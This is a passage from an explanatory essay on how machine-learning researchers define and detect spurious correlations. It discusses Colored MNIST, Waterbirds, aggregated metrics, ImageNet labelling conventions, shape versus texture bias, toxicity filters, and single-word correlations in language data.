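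### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, which they made by colouring MNIST's handwritten digits. They gave each image the label 0 if its digit was 0 to 4 and the label 1 if it was 5 to 9. Then they flipped a random 25 per cent of the labels, so that even a model that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly only 75 per cent of the time. Finally, they coloured images with label 1 red and those with label 0 green, but swapped the colours in 20 per cent of images in one training environment, 10 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment.

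Colour therefore matches the label in 85 per cent of the pooled training images. A model with access to both features should always predict from colour, because colour is right in 65 per cent of cases where the colour and the digit indicate different labels. At test, predicting from colour is right in 10 per cent of cases.

| Rule or model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
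|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% and 90% | 10% |
| Follow the digit | 75% and 75% | 75% |
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network with IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network with ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The bottom three rows are results from the experiment. The network with ordinary training relied mainly on colour. IRMv1 scored about 17 points lower than that network in training but about 50 points higher at test, which brought it close to the score of a network given no colour information.

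This result is striking because the method was never told to ignore colour, but the experiment favoured the method. The digit's relation to the label was exactly constant and the colour's was not, a difference that is seldom so clear in real data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a rerun in which colour was the invariant feature and the digit was not, which made IRMv1's failures easier to see. The theory is also incomplete. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in training carries over to other environments for linear models but not for neural networks. The proof requires more training environments as the model grows, though two were enough for the neural network in the original experiment.

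Colored MNIST also shows that whether a feature counts as spurious can depend on how the definition is worded. In the test environment, colour predicts the label as well as it did in the better of the two training environments, because reversing the colour rule from training gives the right label 90 per cent of the time. Colour is therefore not independent of the label in deployment, so it isn't spurious by Tanaka and colleagues' definition.

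### Waterbirds and the worst group

The training data may come from one source, with no separate environments to compare. In this case, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups. Each group combines one label with one value of an attribute that the researchers already suspect of being spurious.

They built a dataset called Waterbirds to test the idea. They took photographs from a collection that marks which pixels belong to the bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95 per cent of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training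 images.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}.$$

The table gives approximate group sizes, worked out from the figures above, and the accuracy of an invented model.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,490 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 180 | 80% |
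| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,060 | 95% |

The worst-group accuracy is 60 per cent. The average is about 97 per cent if each group counts in proportion to its size, and 83.5 per cent if all four count equally. Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the backgrounds in their test set, so that the rare groups had enough images to measure. They then weighted the average by the groups' proportions in the training data. With ordinary training, their network had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent.

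The connection with failure on other data is that they want a model to handle any mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$ and the shares $q_g$ add up to 1. The loss is always highest on the mixture made up entirely of the worst group, so good performance in that group guarantees performance at least as good in every mixture, including one in which most waterbirds live in forests.

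Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to reduce the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. This helped little on some data, because a large network can fit every training image, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. It worked better when they also kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly. In their final comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7 per cent with ordinary training to 91.4 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent.

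Someone must first name the suspect attribute. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on prior knowledge of the spurious correlation, although that knowledge needn't be perfect. Another of their tasks was to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities, with gender as the suspect attribute. When they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent using gender itself and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training.

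The celebrity photographs also cast doubt on the idea that worst-group accuracy measures performance in deployment. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images, and the score is determined by accuracy on that group alone. Nobody expects to run a hair-colour classifier on a population of only blond men. The score makes more sense as a test of whether the model serves every group decently, which is a reasonable requirement but does not predict performance in deployment. Barsbey and colleagues list gender as the core feature of the same photographs and hair colour as the spurious one. That may be a slip, but the photographs could be used to train a classifier for either feature.

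### What an average can hide

Researchers disagree about whether correlations of this kind often do harm outside purpose-built datasets. Those who compared many models on standard benchmarks often found that the most accurate models in the original setting were also the most accurate in a new one, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". If models gained accuracy by exploiting correlations that don't hold in the new setting, the best ones should have lost the most accuracy there, so many researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

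*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by Marzyeh Ghassemi at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), challenged this inference. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks, varying the design, starting parameters and training settings. They measured each model's accuracy on held-back data from the original setting and recorded which examples from the new setting it got right. They then used a search procedure called OODSelect to look for a subset of the new examples on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation, across models, with accuracy in the original setting. To guard against chance, they checked each subset on models not used in the search.

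The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the original setting tended to have lower accuracy on the subset.

| Task | New setting | New examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (75%) |
| Toxic online comments | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (50%) |
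| Tumours in tissue slides | One new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (40%) |
| Tumours in tissue slides | A different new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (25%) |
| Objects in photographs | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Animals on wildlife cameras | Another camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in pictures | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full new set and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose model A is better than model B at the first hospital. At the second, three-quarters of patients belong to a group for which A is right 70 per cent of the time and B 72 per cent. For the remaining quarter, A is right 95 per cent of the time and B 75 per cent. Overall, A's accuracy is 76 per cent and B's is 73 per cent. A hospital that looked only at the averages would choose A,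 even though it is less accurate for the group that includes most of its patients.

The subsets were not just collections of hard cases. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked out the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, whereas random subsets kept the full set's positive correlation. At the new camera site, the pictures in the subset tended to show bobcats partly hidden or in infrared, while the rest showed them centred and in daylight, much as in training. Among the X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest.

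In an MIT news article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Ghassemi makes a stronger claim, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The experiment supports a weaker claim. A correlation of −0.3 across hundreds of models is a tendency with many exceptions, and does not show that the best model performs worst. A reversal over 75 per cent of the X-rays also does not show that better models do worse on each of them. A smaller group with a strong reversal, combined with X-rays on which all the models do about equally well, would produce the same figure. Wrong labels might also contribute, because a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often.

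Even so, the study undermines the argument from accuracy on the line, since a correlation can be positive over a whole dataset and negative over a large part of it. The study gives less evidence about which features are responsible. Salaudeen and colleagues had an AI system describe what set the selected pictures apart, but they did not consider answers such as "extreme weather conditions" reliable.

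### Choosing the distributions that count

Salaudeen and colleagues mention a rival interpretation, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds over the whole new set. Both sides can accept the same definition and X-rays, but they disagree about whether "deployment" means all the patients at the new hospital or also any large group among them.

Requiring a correlation to hold everywhere does not avoid this choice. For any feature and label, there is a possible distribution in which they are unrelated and another in which their relation is reversed. Bell and Wang conclude that if a correlation had to hold under all distributions, every correlation would be spurious. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) similarly states that no predictor comes with any guarantee if the training and test settings can differ arbitrarily.

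Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, proved a similar result without letting the relation between input and label change. In their setting, a fixed rule labels every input, and only the inputs the model sees in training vary. Given any three different yes-or-no rules over infinitely many inputs, at least two must give the same answer on each input, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the whole training set is drawn from the inputs where that pair agrees, the training data will be identical whichever of the two rules is correct, so any learning method must go wrong for at least one of them. No amount of additional data of the same kind will help.

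The network that learned to tell stars from moons by position was in a similar situation, because shape and position gave the same answer on every training picture. The theorem applies when a model must recover the rule exactly, which is more than most developers need. But Yang and colleagues add that tolerating some error doesn't remove the difficulty. A developer still needs an assumption that connects the inputs the model has seen with those it hasn't.

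Researchers make that assumption in different ways. Arjovsky and colleagues limit "all environments" to those that leave the average label the same, given its direct causes, and keep the noise in the label within bounds. This still allows extreme changes, such as switching off the Sun. Under this restriction, a predictor is invariant across all environments exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes, which brings back the causal definition. Sagawa and colleagues admit only mixtures of chosen groups. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the causal features take overlapping values in training and in use, and cites a proof that generalisation is otherwise impossible even in a simple linear problem.

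Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which distributions a model should generalise to, and that some ask only for generalisation to "natural" shifts or "real-world scenarios". A correlation might hold in another city but fail on another continent, and either shift could count as natural.

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that a definition may be relative to a setting and still be objective, just as a train's speed is relative to the ground but is not a matter of opinion. Once a hospital says it will use a model on its own emergency patients next year, anyone can check whether the relation between the token and pneumonia among those patients matches the training data, whatever they think the model ought to be doing. Yang and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this. If the order in which inputs become available is fixed and only finitely many rules are possible, enough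 data will always identify the right one.

An experiment by Tanaka and colleagues shows how precisely a setting can be stated. Some computer programs search for the lowest point of a mathematical landscape using only comparisons of which of two points is lower. Stretching the vertical scale unevenly doesn't affect these programs if the order of the heights stays the same. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two such programs would do better on a given landscape. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.85 on ordinary test landscapes and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching can't alter scored 0.45 on both. If the deployment setting is stretched landscapes, the unrestricted model clearly depends on spurious features. If it is ordinary landscapes, the unrestricted model is much better than the restricted one, and the definition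 gives no reason to call its features spurious.

So the reply works, but it depends mostly on how the setting is stated. A hospital that describes next year's patients is making a forecast, which a new scanner or a new disease could make wrong. The hospital must also decide how finely to divide its patients, and the rival interpretations of the X-ray study disagree on this point. A model released to the public has no single setting. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers and intended users should each define their own tests, which would make sense only if the two groups could reasonably want different ones.

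For some large models, it is unclear whether the test data is new to them. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that handle both images and text, and found no reversal on the selected examples. They declined to call this robustness because the models had not been trained specifically on either setting. Both settings might have been new to the models, or neither might have been, if the public datasets were in their training data.

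Stating the setting also doesn't address correlations that are objectionable but stable. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of gender and occupation, which can bias recommendation systems. If men hold most engineering jobs both in the training data and wherever the system is used, a model that recommends engineering jobs mainly to men may stay accurate in deployment. Its use of gender would then not be spurious by this definition, and anyone who objects to it would need a reason other than failure on new data.

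## The view that spurious means not what the developer wanted

Many researchers would call a job recommender's use of gender spurious even if the recommender stayed accurate, because nobody wanted it to rely on gender. On this view, a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the function the developer intended the model to learn. Bell and Wang argue that most judgements of spuriousness in machine learning are based on expectations about what a model should use.

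### What 287 papers give as their reason

Their evidence is a survey of research papers, published in *Big Data & Society*. A search returned 713 papers. They read 200 closely, kept 65, and used those to list the reasons researchers give for calling a correlation undesirable. They then went through the other 513 with a trained assistant, removed irrelevant papers and poor preprints, and sorted the rest by the reasons on that list. They looked for reasons the list lacked and found none. This second round added 222 papers, for a total of 287.

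| Reason | What the model should use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Correlations that bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Correlations a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causation | Correlations that reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

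Bell and Wang call the first four "pragmatic frames", meaning practical reasons for objecting to a correlation. The counts add up to 375 because many papers give more than one reason. Ye and colleagues, for example, start from the statistical definition, describe backgrounds and textures as "non-essential", explain that such features are called spurious because they change when the data shift, and warn of social harm in health care. Their survey could fit under four of the five headings. Their formal definition adds that a spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label. It is hard to see how such an attribute could be correlated with the label, unless "predictive" means something like "relevant".

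The survey covers what researchers publish, and Bell and Wang acknowledge that they did not observe anyone at work. A researcher might mention fairness in an introduction because reviewers like to see it, but measure only accuracy on shifted data. The counts also can't be used to judge which reasons are good. The second round used a list drawn up in the first, so it is a little less surprising that the list was long enough. Bell and Wang expect new reasons to appear as the technology changes.

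### Relevance, and a man with a fish

Developers of older image-recognition programs had to decide in advance which properties of a picture were relevant. They wrote code to extract those properties, and the model received nothing else. A deep network extracts its own features from the raw pixels, so the developer learns only afterwards, if at all, which ones it uses. Researchers tend to call these features spurious when the developer would not have picked them.

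One definition that Bell and Wang quote makes the idea fairly precise. It counts a feature as spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the "true labeling function". Write $f^*$ for that function, $A$ for the feature, and $x_{A=a}$ for the input $x$ edited so that the feature has the value $a$. The definition then amounts to two conditions:

$$P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid A)\neq P_{\text{train}}(Y), \qquad f^*(x_{A=a})=f^*(x_{A=a'})\ \text{ for all } x, a, a'.$$

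The first condition requires the feature to carry information about the label in the training data. The second requires that editing the feature never changes the correct answer. This second condition resembles Veitch and colleagues' counterfactual invariance, but it constrains the correct rule, $f^*$, rather than the model's predictions. If somebody has written down $f^*$, anyone can check whether a feature meets both conditions. Usually nobody has, so researchers rely on a convention about what counts as the subject of a picture.

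Bell and Wang illustrate the convention with a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection in which each picture has one of 1,000 labels. The photograph shows a person posing with a fish they have caught, and its label is "tench", the kind of fish. ImageNet has labels for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person". Because the photograph's single label names the fish, only the fish's pixels count as relevant, and the hands, face and scenery are all potentially spurious.

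The person in the picture would probably describe it as a photograph of an angler. If ImageNet's makers had included "angler" in their list and given the photograph that label, the hands would be a core feature. The fish might even be the spurious one, since fishmongers hold fish too. In a task with one label per image, the developers' choice of label therefore makes everything except the labelled object irrelevant, even though a different label would leave the image unchanged.

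Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, turned this convention into a procedure. They define core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. They took a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and for each of 232 ImageNet classes selected the five internal units that contributed most to predicting that class. They showed crowd workers the images that activated each unit most strongly, with heatmaps, next to a definition of the object. Five workers then judged whether the highlighted area belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most of the workers chose either a separate object or the background. By this test, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, spread over 93 classes.

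The spurious features included flowers, and Bell and Wang single out those that accompany insects. The procedure was almost certain to classify these flowers as spurious because a flower is not part of a bee. But bees feed on flowers, so people who want to photograph bees look for them there. This correlation has a cause, and it would probably persist in most new photographs of bees.

For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), the workers judged all five features spurious. Singla and Feizi take this as a warning that a network can be accurate for the wrong reasons, and they may be right. But a space bar removed from its keyboard is a plain strip of plastic. The network was probably relying on the neighbouring keys, and their presence is close to what makes the strip a space bar.

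Developers can still learn something new from the procedure. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes, or male ducks, with 95.4 per cent accuracy. When Singla and Feizi added mild noise to any region marked as spurious, such as the water, accuracy dropped by at least 41.5 per cent. Noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 per cent. This is a concern for anyone who wants to find ducks on a lawn, but less so for someone counting ducks on a lake, as long as the images have little noise.

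### Human-likeness, and a cat with an elephant's skin

Ye and colleagues list texture as a non-essential feature. But an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so its texture should be a core feature by Singla and Feizi's definition. The usual objection to texture is instead that people don't rely on it much.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks). They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that matched the shape and $n_t$ the number that matched the texture, the shape bias is

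$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture of an image, 95.9 per cent of people's answers and 22.1 per cent of a ResNet-50's matched the shape. For three other networks, the figure was between 17 and 43 per cent.

The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose to 81 per cent, and it coped better with every kind of image distortion they tried except blurring. Another version, trained on both the ordinary and repainted images and then again on the ordinary ones, was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the network trained only on those, at 76.7 against 76.1 per cent. These results suggested that making a network more human-like could be a way to improve its generalisation rather than a separate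 goal.

The participants had been told that there was no right or wrong answer, which seems reasonable for an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. The network's answer is a mistake only if we assume that machines should see as people do. Geirhos and other colleagues made this assumption in their 2020 paper on shortcuts, where they wrote that a rule based on texture alone misses what object recognition means for human vision.

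Newer models are often closer to people in how much they rely on shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested models that combine an image network with a language model. On multiple-choice questions, their shape bias ranged from about 53 to 74 per cent, and changing the wording of the prompt could bring it as low as 49 or as high as 72. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, started training with blurred, faint and poorly coloured pictures and gradually sharpened them to imitate how a child's eyesight develops. This raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 34 to 90 per cent. According to *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), several recent transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, hold enough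 information about shape to separate a figure from its background even when the textures are random. Standard image networks, however, still relied mostly on texture in the tests described in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), and training them with the help of language moved them towards shape.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure a network's reliance on texture. A picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but in an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the shape and the fur indicate a cat. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them. They concluded that such networks depend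 mainly on local shape.

However, shuffling 36 squares may do more damage than smoothing. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared blurring with warping at strengths that made the categories about equally hard to tell apart by a separate measure. At those strengths, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that they rely on texture. This result may not be conclusive, because it depends on the separate measure, which uses simple hand-designed features.

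The human data in the comparison also have problems. Burgert and colleagues point out that participants in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, and people are unlikely to go by a texture they don't recognise.

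Bell and Wang's broader objection is that judging models by human-likeness requires a complete and universal account of how people see, and no such account exists. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception changed substantially when researchers repeated the work elsewhere. Some researchers want a model's inner workings to be human-like as well as its answers. Brains and chips differ at the finest level, so the two have to be compared at a coarser one. That comparison needs an agreed list of the building blocks of human thought, and without one almost any rule could be accepted as human-like or dismissed as spurious.

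Variation between people may not matter much in the cat example. In the data that Lu and colleagues use, even children aged four to six went by shape in 88 per cent of cases. A bigger difficulty is that developers often want a system to outperform people, as in medical diagnosis. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied heavily on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture, perhaps because farmland and housing look like patterns from above. Forcing a land-use classifier to rely on shape, as people do with cats, would probably make it worse.

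Human-likeness makes most sense as a standard when human usage determines the label. "Cat" means what people call a cat, so if nearly everyone calls a picture of an animal with grey, wrinkled skin a cat, a network that answers "elephant" has mislabelled it. But a laboratory test determines whether a tumour is malignant, regardless of how doctors look at it. If a network predicts the test result by a rule that no doctor would use, the rule might be a shortcut or a discovery.

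### Harm, and correlations that stay true

A correlation can do harm because it stops holding or holds only for some people, as when a voice assistant fails to understand an accent that was rare in its training data. Other correlations do harm even though they remain accurate.

CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs in which Sagawa and colleagues treated gender as spurious for hair colour, is a mild case. A caption in their paper describes the correlation between label and spurious feature as not holding at test time, but the counts in *ExMap* (2024) show that it does hold in CelebA's test set. In the training photographs, 24 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men are blond, compared with 20 and 2 per cent in the test photographs. The correlation disappears only if researchers score each group separately or give the groups equal weight.

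Gender alone is nearly useless for predicting whether the person in a photograph is blond. Most of the women are not blond, so the best rule based only on gender is to answer "not blond" every time, which is right for 85 per cent of the training photographs. Gender can help only when the hair colour is unclear. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network was right 94.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 41.1 per cent of the time for blond men, its worst group.

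Bell and Wang observe that researchers call this correlation between gender and hair colour spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although mistakes about hair colour are unlikely to hurt anyone much. Researchers could have chosen other features. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines seven, including heavy make-up, youth, pale skin and a big nose, and reports unequal accuracy across the groups they define. Gender is also an odd feature to isolate in a photograph. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a network has to infer it from many simpler features, none of which need be exclusive to one gender. A network that often fails to label blond men as blond may therefore be responding to stubble and the absence of lipstick. The paper also notes that some of CelebA's labels are wrong.

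The stakes are higher when a program decides which online comments to remove. In the paper introducing *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) explain that detection systems often flag harmless text that mentions these groups because they are so often the targets of abuse. The paper calls this an over-reliance on spurious correlations. Bell and Wang describe the same correlation as true, stable and unfortunate.

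An accurate statistic can produce an unfair result. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of all comments are abusive, but 40 per cent of those that name a certain group are. Suppose also that the rest of a comment's wording is twice as common in abusive comments as in civil ones. The comment then has an 18 per cent chance of being abusive if it doesn't name the group and a 57 per cent chance if it does. A filter that removes any comment more likely to be abusive than not will therefore delete it only if it names the group. Most such deletions will be correct, but 43 of every 100 will remove civil comments, and members of the group may well have written many of those.

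Giving a system more evidence can reduce this problem. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) compares systems that detect toxic speech from a transcript with systems that also use the recording. Access to the audio reduced false alarms on remarks that mentioned a group, and eliminated them on ambiguous remarks. Written comments have no tone of voice, so a text filter has less evidence to weigh against the group's name.

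An image generator may produce mostly women in hospitals when asked for "a nurse" and mostly men in boardrooms when asked for "a CEO". Most nurses in the world are women and most chief executives of the largest American companies are men, so the generator has learned something true, but people may still reasonably object that it reinforces a stereotype. Bell and Wang describe a choice between showing the world as it is and showing it as it might become. Even the first option requires a further decision, because a generator that always drew the most typical nurse would draw no men, which would misrepresent the world.

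### Opposite verdicts on one feature

The four reasons often lead to the same conclusion, as with the metal token on a chest X-ray, which fails on all of them. The table gives cases where they plausibly lead to different conclusions, though a reader could dispute several entries.

| Feature and label | Relevant to the task? | Holds in new data? | Would people use it? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
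| Flowers, for a bee | No | Usually | Yes, if the bee is blurred | Yes |
| Skin texture, for an elephant | Disputed | In photographs, less so in drawings | Less than shape | Yes |
| Gender, for blond hair | No | Yes, within CelebA | Perhaps, in poor light | Disputed |
| A group's name, for abuse | Partly | Yes | Often | No |
| Being a woman, for "nurse" | No | Yes | Often | No |

In the last row, human-likeness and harmfulness conflict. Many people asked to imagine a nurse would imagine a woman, so a generator that depicts nurses as women is behaving like a person, which is what its critics object to. Bell and Wang point out more generally that developers may want a system to avoid human bias, in which case resembling people counts against it.

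Making a network more human-like can also make it less accurate. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways and found that the more accurate ones tended to respond more strongly to both shape and texture. Lu and colleagues found that increasing shape bias to 70 per cent raised accuracy from 63 to 65 per cent, but increasing it to 83 per cent left accuracy about four points below where it started. A developer who wants the most human-like network and one who wants the most accurate network should therefore choose different versions, and they would disagree about how much of the remaining reliance on texture is spurious.

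The reasons can also lead people to notice different features. Singla and Feizi warn that their procedure may miss features with no particular location in a picture, such as gender and race. A developer who checked only for irrelevant objects and backgrounds could approve a network that someone concerned with harm would reject.

### In the eye of the beholder

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". Their survey shows that researchers call correlations spurious for different reasons, and the tench example shows that one photograph can support opposite verdicts. But that doesn't mean all verdicts are equally good, because a verdict that depends on a stated task can still be checked, just like one that depends on a stated deployment setting.

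Much of the judgement about whether a correlation is spurious becomes a matter of fact once someone states the task. Hands help a network identify tench in ImageNet, presumably because few of the other 999 classes are things that people hold up for a camera. But if an angling club wants an app that names the species in its members' photographs, nearly every photograph will include hands, so hands can't help to tell a tench from a bream. If a river authority wants to count tench with an underwater camera, there will be no hands in the images. A network that identifies tench by the hands around them is unsuitable for both tasks, whether or not its developer considers hands relevant.

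People can also criticise the task, or the developer's idea of what it requires, for reasons other than their own preferences. If a platform filters abuse to protect gay users and its filter deletes the sentence "I am a gay man", the filter fails by the platform's own standard. A developer who assumes that texture is irrelevant to satellite images has made a factual mistake, and Burgert and colleagues' results are evidence against the assumption.

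A definition can depend on someone's choices and still be exact, as research on toxic comments shows. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines unintended bias relative to a test set and a list of input features, both of which the user supplies. The paper's own list contains common terms for demographic groups. Someone who thinks it leaves out a group can add the term, run the test again and publish a different result, and everyone can see why the two results differ.

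Even after all this, two people might accept every statistic about nurses, know exactly how an image generator behaves, and still disagree about what it should draw. A publisher illustrating a report on today's hospitals and one making a careers leaflet for schoolboys have good reasons to want different pictures. A general-purpose generator serves both, so its developer has to choose a default, and data alone can't settle that choice. Bell and Wang's phrase fits this case best. But the dispute is still about what the pictures are for, and people can give each other reasons about that.

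The phrase also describes current research practice fairly well. Bell and Wang found that researchers only occasionally define spuriousness explicitly and more often leave it loosely stated. If a paper calls backgrounds irrelevant without saying what the classifier is for, readers can't tell whether that is correct. Someone who later uses the same data to study where animals live needs the backgrounds, but may adopt the judgement that they are irrelevant without noticing that anyone made it.

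## The dispute over single words in language data

Language researchers have argued over a rule that would make many of these judgements unnecessary. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in any task that requires understanding language. This includes correlations that make obvious sense, such as the one between "amazing" and a favourable film review.

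### Why "amazing" should carry no information

A reviewer can write "not amazing", call a film "an amazing waste of money", or use "amazing" sarcastically, so a competent speaker reads the whole sentence before judging whether the review is positive. Most reviewers who write "amazing" do mean it as praise, but Gardner and colleagues regard that as a fact about how people write film reviews. A model that has learned only this fact can score well on ordinary reviews without being able to interpret "not".

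They call a task a competency problem if no single feature is informative by itself. For a feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a word, and $k$ possible labels, this means

$$P(y \mid x_i)=\frac{1}{k}\quad\text{for every label } y \text{ and every feature } x_i.$$

If reviews are either positive or negative, half of those containing "amazing" should be negative. All the information about the label then lies in how the words combine.

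Real datasets don't look like this, and a simple model of data collection shows why making them larger doesn't help. In the model, a collector draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a negative example contains "amazing", the collector discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Of the remaining examples that contain "amazing", the share that are positive is $1/(2-r)$, or two-thirds if $r$ is a half. Collecting ten times as much data leaves the share at two-thirds and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

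To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word appears, $\hat p$ is the share of those appearances that come with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. The larger $z$ is, the less likely it is that chance alone would produce such an imbalance.

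They applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label says whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). With three labels, $p_0$ is a third. Since they were testing 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5. A word that appears 100 times crosses it only if at least about 57 per cent of its appearances come with one label, but for a word that appears 10,000 times, 36 per cent is enough.

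A very large number of words crossed the threshold. Earlier methods had found extreme cases such as "nobody", which nearly always accompanies contradiction. The new test also picked out "for" and "to" as signs of a neutral pair, and "there" and "near" as signs of entailment. Models learn some of these weaker associations. After ALBERT, a relative of BERT, had been trained on SNLI, Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input. The model gave each label a higher average probability for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, a one-word input is very unnatural, so the experiment may not show how the model treats the same word in a sentence.

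Other researchers had identified a subset of SNLI that trains models to generalise better than the full set does. Gardner and colleagues found that far fewer words were out of balance in this subset than in a random subset of the same size. This supports their rule and the idea that these imbalances matter, but it isn't conclusive because the subset may differ in other ways too.

Correcting an imbalance by hand is difficult because the edits can reverse it instead of removing it. Suppose that 80 per cent of reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and editors rewrite every review to reverse its verdict while keeping that word. Then 80 per cent of the edited reviews are negative. Gardner and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that edits should reverse the label about half the time to remove the imbalance. Most of the imbalances disappeared in an edited set of yes-or-no questions,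 where the median rate of label reversal for a word was 43 per cent. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the words remained as unbalanced as before.

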